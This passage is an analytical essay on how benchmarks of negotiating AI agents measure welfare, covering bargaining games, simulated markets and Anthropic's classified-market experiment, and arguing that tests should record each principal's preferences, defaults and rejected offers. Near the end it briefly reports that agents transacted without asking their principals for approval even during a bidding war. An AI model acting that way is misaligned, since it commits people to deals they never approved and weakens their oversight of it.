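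The benchmark also includes five interventions, which Cobben and colleagues tried on six of the models. Advice from a trusted mediator worked best, raising the share of outcomes with the highest total by 31 percentage points. But the mediator recommends the action that leads to the highest Nash product, so it in effect tells the model the answer. The result shows that models will follow good advice, but it does not show that a mediator could work out what to advise when the principals' preferences are private.

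In Chicken, a model that read that the other player had signed a binding contract to swerve often drove straight on. Because both players received this assurance about each other, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%. Measured by summed welfare, these are just bad outcomes, but with Hayek's account we can also identify what went wrong, since each player's plan relied on an action that the other did not intend to take.

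Many of the stories involve people who have no payoffs. In one, two psychiatrists running the same drug trial can each rush patients through the consent process. The patients bear much of the risk, but the payoff table covers only the psychiatrists. Protecting the patients still scores higher, because GPT-5.1 wrote the story so that careful consent is best for the two psychiatrists together. If both had gained from rushing, the same rule would have given rushing the higher score.

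### Deals that leave one party out

In 2024, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published a test in which six parties negotiate over a construction project. The parties must settle five issues, such as how tall to build a tower, and there are 720 possible deals. Each party has a private score for every deal, up to 100, and a minimum score it needs. After 24 rounds of proposals, the first party makes the final proposal. The deal counts as a success if at least five parties reach their minimums, including both parties that have a veto.

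Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the test with more models, playing 20 games with each. As a baseline, they also wrote a simple program in which each party in turn takes the issues in random order and adjusts the latest deal until that party reaches its own minimum. The table shows some of their results for the basic version of the game.

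| Negotiator | At least five parties reach their minimums | All six do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 10% |
| Simple program | 63% | 47% |

Qwen2.5-72B reached 17 successful deals in 20 games, and each left exactly one party below its minimum. If a party would rather have no deal than one below its minimum, all 17 fail the mutual-gain test. Qwen2.5-72B is well ahead of the simple program on the official measure but far behind it on this stricter test.

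The official measure also allows five parties to succeed by giving up on a difficult sixth. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues told one party to try to prevent a deal, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 55% to 90%, while its rate of unanimous deals fell from 5% to zero. Chance may account for some of the change, since there were only 20 games in each condition.

To check whether the models were ganging up on a single party, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues calculated the sum, minimum and product of the parties' scores for each proposal. The sum tended to fall during the negotiation with the weak model Phi-3.5-mini and rise with a stronger model. The minimum and product followed much the same pattern, which the researchers took as evidence that nobody was dominating.

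This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the minimum and the product use each party's raw score instead of its gain over the score that party needs. The next table shows how this can mislead, using two invented deals between a party that needs 60 and a party that needs 20.

| | First party (needs 60) | Second party (needs 20) | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 55 | 50 | 105 | 50 | 2,750 |
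| Deal B | 65 | 30 | 95 | 30 | 1,950 |

All three measures rank deal A above deal B, although the first party would refuse A. Deal B gives both parties more than their minimums. A Nash product calculated from those minimums would exclude A and give B a score of 5 × 10 = 50.

As in the benchmark of dilemmas, the choice of game affects how often the criteria disagree. In the basic version, 55 of the 720 possible deals meet the official standard, and only 12 of those satisfy all six parties. In another version, game 3, 55 deals again meet the standard, but 35 satisfy everyone. Qwen2.5-72B scored 80% on both measures there. Someone who looked only at game 3 might conclude that it doesn't matter whether a deal needs five parties or six.

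One of the test's measures is how often an agent proposes a deal that falls short of its own party's minimum, which requires no comparison between parties. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B did this in 0.2% of its proposals and Mixtral-8x7B in 24%. Since the designers know every party's score for every deal, they could also check each final deal for alternatives that all six parties would prefer, without running another negotiation.

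### Total reward and equality

Researchers who train agents by trial and error often report two figures, the group's total reward and how equally the agents share it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses both for two simulated games. In *Cleanup*, an agent earns a point for each apple it picks, but apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns nothing. In *Harvest*, apples stop growing back in any area the agents have picked bare.

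Instead of rewarding each agent only for its own apples, Wei and colleagues trained it to maximise a mixture. For two agents, the formula is:

value = [α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here "own" is the agent's expected future reward, "other" is the other agent's, and α sets how selfish the agent is. As in the earlier family of scores, the value ranges from a weighted sum, here at ρ = 1, towards the minimum as ρ falls. Agents trained this way earned more in total and shared it more equally than ordinary agents or agents that were only averse to inequality.

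Both figures can improve and still leave someone worse off. If two agents' rewards change from 10 and 2 to 7 and 6, the total rises from 12 to 13 and the gap shrinks from 8 to 1, but the first agent loses 3. To find out whether this happened, an evaluator would need each agent's reward under both training methods.

Even those figures might not be enough to identify Pareto improvements. The agent that cleans the river in one training run may pick apples in the next, so "the first agent" in one run doesn't correspond to any particular agent in another. The comparison makes sense only if each agent acts for the same principal throughout. But an agent trained to value other agents' rewards would then no longer have quite the same preferences as its principal. If it spent its time cleaning the river for everyone else, its principal might want a different agent.

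### Simulated markets

The designers of a simulated market know what every agent wants because they assign the preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes markets in which five agents propose partnerships to five others, and every agent has a fixed ranking of possible partners. It compares free negotiation with formal matching procedures and concludes that the procedures are necessary for good results. The agents came closest to what the designers intended when the procedure was strategy-proof, meaning that no agent could gain by misreporting its preferences.

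Because the rankings are known, an evaluator can look for two agents who would each prefer the other to their assigned partners. Such a pair has missed a deal that would benefit both, although making it might hurt the partners they leave behind. To calculate total welfare, the evaluator must first turn the rankings into numbers. Giving 5 points for a first choice, 4 for a second and so on would assume that each step down the list matters equally to everyone.

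According to a widely repeated figure, congestion can destroy 88% of the value of markets of AI agents. Knowledge Problem reports this as a finding by Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, their essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, is the primary source. It describes a simulation and links to the code.

In the simulation, customers look for service providers such as contractors. Each customer cares about six attributes to different degrees, which the designers represent as six weights that add up to 1. A match forms if it is good enough for both sides. Its quality is the sum of the provider's scores on the six attributes, each multiplied by the customer's weight for it, minus search costs. The platform doesn't know the true weights, so it infers them from either a standard form or a free-form description that an AI model reads.

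At first, AI helped. Descriptions led to better matches than forms did, mostly because the model could extract more information from untidy text. Its ability to ask follow-up questions added little. But when every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests and their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, so they answered only about a fifth as many requests as before. Net welfare fell by 88%. Most of the loss disappeared when Krishnan and Imas introduced prices, which let agents signal how much they wanted a particular match.

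The 88% figure measures summed welfare. The designers made each customer's weights add up to 1, so a good match for one customer counts about as much as a good match for another. An evaluator could instead use the same data to count the customer-provider pairs in which both sides would have accepted a match but never made contact. Congestion would look bad by this measure too.

The two criteria are more likely to diverge over the remedy. Prices favour customers who are able and willing to pay, so some customers may do worse than they did in the crowded market. The recovery in total welfare doesn't show whether this happened, so an evaluator would have to compare each customer's result before and after prices were introduced. The essay reports only one simulation, with invented preferences and a limit on how many requests providers can answer. *The Coasean Singularity?* treats the net effect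 of AI agents on welfare as an open empirical question.

Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses and deal with the businesses' agents. In the simulation, leading models came close to the best attainable welfare only under ideal search conditions, and results worsened as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

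On the coordination view, an agent that habitually accepts the first offer fails to find better deals. Suppose a customer's agent books the first restaurant to reply, although a second would have suited the customer better and wanted the booking just as much. The customer and the second restaurant have both missed a deal they would have preferred. But if the agent switched, the first restaurant would lose its booking, so the switch wouldn't be a Pareto improvement for all three. A score based on customers' welfare would count the switch as a gain without including the first restaurant's loss.

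### What employees did not notice

In Anthropic's classified market, real people wanted the goods, and the company could ask them what they thought of the results. Anthropic ran four versions at the same time on Slack. In two of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees actually exchanged goods for only one run, an all-Opus one that produced the 186 deals.

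The stronger model did better in the mixed markets. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents made about two more deals each than Haiku agents. They also sold items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less. According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, the median item cost $12, so each price difference was about a fifth of the median.

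A change in price doesn't affect summed welfare in dollars. Suppose a lamp is worth $8 to its owner and $20 to a buyer. At a price of $12, the owner gains $4 and the buyer gains $8. If a stronger agent gets the owner $2.68 more, the owner gains $6.68 and the buyer gains $5.32. Their combined gain is $12 either way. The coordination view also gives no reason to prefer either price.

The extra deals are different because each one could raise the total, and each one that didn't happen could be a missed mutual gain. But the reported results don't show whether the Haiku agents overlooked good deals or the Opus agents pushed people into marginal ones. To tell, an evaluator would need to know what each item was worth to its owner and to potential buyers. The value of the goods traded can't replace that information, because it depends on price. At the higher price, the lamp would have added $14.68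 to that figure instead of $12, but the trade would have been no more beneficial.

Running the same market four times partly solves the problem. If Ana's Opus agent sold her lamp to Ben in one run and her Haiku agent failed to sell it in another, Ana and Ben may have missed a deal in the second run that both wanted. Someone could then ask them whether they preferred the trade.

Ninzaverse reports that participants rated the fairness of deals almost the same with either model, at 4.05 out of 7 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in another, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, there would be a 17% chance of at least 17 picking Opus. With so few people, these results don't show whether participants could tell the difference.

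The only deals that anyone carried out came from a run in which everyone had Opus, so Ninzaverse is wrong to conclude that people with the smaller model "lost real money". In a real market with unequal agents, though, the losses would be just as hard to notice. Ana sees what her agent got for the lamp, but not what another agent would have got. She may be satisfied with a poor price, just as she may be satisfied with W if nobody tells her that X was available.

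High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that agents found all the mutual gains, and it is not the same as consent. TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers* notes that the agents did not ask for approval even during a bidding war.

Unequal results can come from the users as well as the model. Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) quotes the abstract of a paper by Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, who found that people vary considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues their aims. They suggest that this could become a new source of economic inequality. A test that gives every agent instructions written by the researchers would not detect these differences, and an average over all participants would hide them.

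### What a test should record

None of these tests would need to adopt both criteria. It would be enough to publish the information that each criterion requires.

| What to record | How it helps to calculate the total | How it helps to judge coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Each principal's preferences | Provides the utilities, if the record includes how strong the preferences are | Provides the rankings, which are enough |
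| The default | Shows how much the agents added | Shows who would have been better off without a deal |
| Offers, including rejected ones | Helps to explain a low total | Separates deals that agents overlooked from deals they refused |
| Other available outcomes | Shows the best attainable total | Shows which outcomes everyone would have preferred |
| Effects on outsiders | Extends the total to everyone affected | Shows whose plans the deal upset |

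The record of preferences should come from the principals, not their agents, because an agent may have misunderstood its principal. It should also be made before the negotiation, since an assistant might persuade Ana to like quiet mornings. Asking her again afterwards would reveal such a change.

Rejected offers show why a gain went unused. Suppose the assistants settle on W, although X is better. The final timetable and the total are the same whatever the reason. If nobody proposed X, the assistants didn't search well enough. If Ben's assistant proposed X and Ana's turned it down, perhaps hoping for Y, they found the better timetable but bargained badly. If both knew about X but thought it wasn't worth further talks, they overlooked nothing.

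A tester can't list every possible outcome in a real market, so any count of missed gains will be incomplete. One practical approach is to search for alternatives after the negotiation, with more time and full access to both sides' preferences, and to report how thorough the search was. Readers can then judge how much it means if the search finds nothing.

To measure how a deal affects outsiders, the tester has to decide before the test who might be affected and what they would have had without the deal. In the drug trial story, the tester would give the patients payoffs of their own. In a simulated market where sellers might collude, the tester would record what customers paid and which ones went without.

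Anyone who publishes a total should also give the result for each principal. Readers can then apply different weights, or see who lost if they reject weighting altogether.

Real principals won't rank hundreds of possible deals, but they could compare a few, such as the deal their agent made, no deal, and two or three of the offers it turned down. If Ana and Ben both say they would have preferred the same rejected offer, the tester has found a missed mutual gain without measuring anyone's utility.
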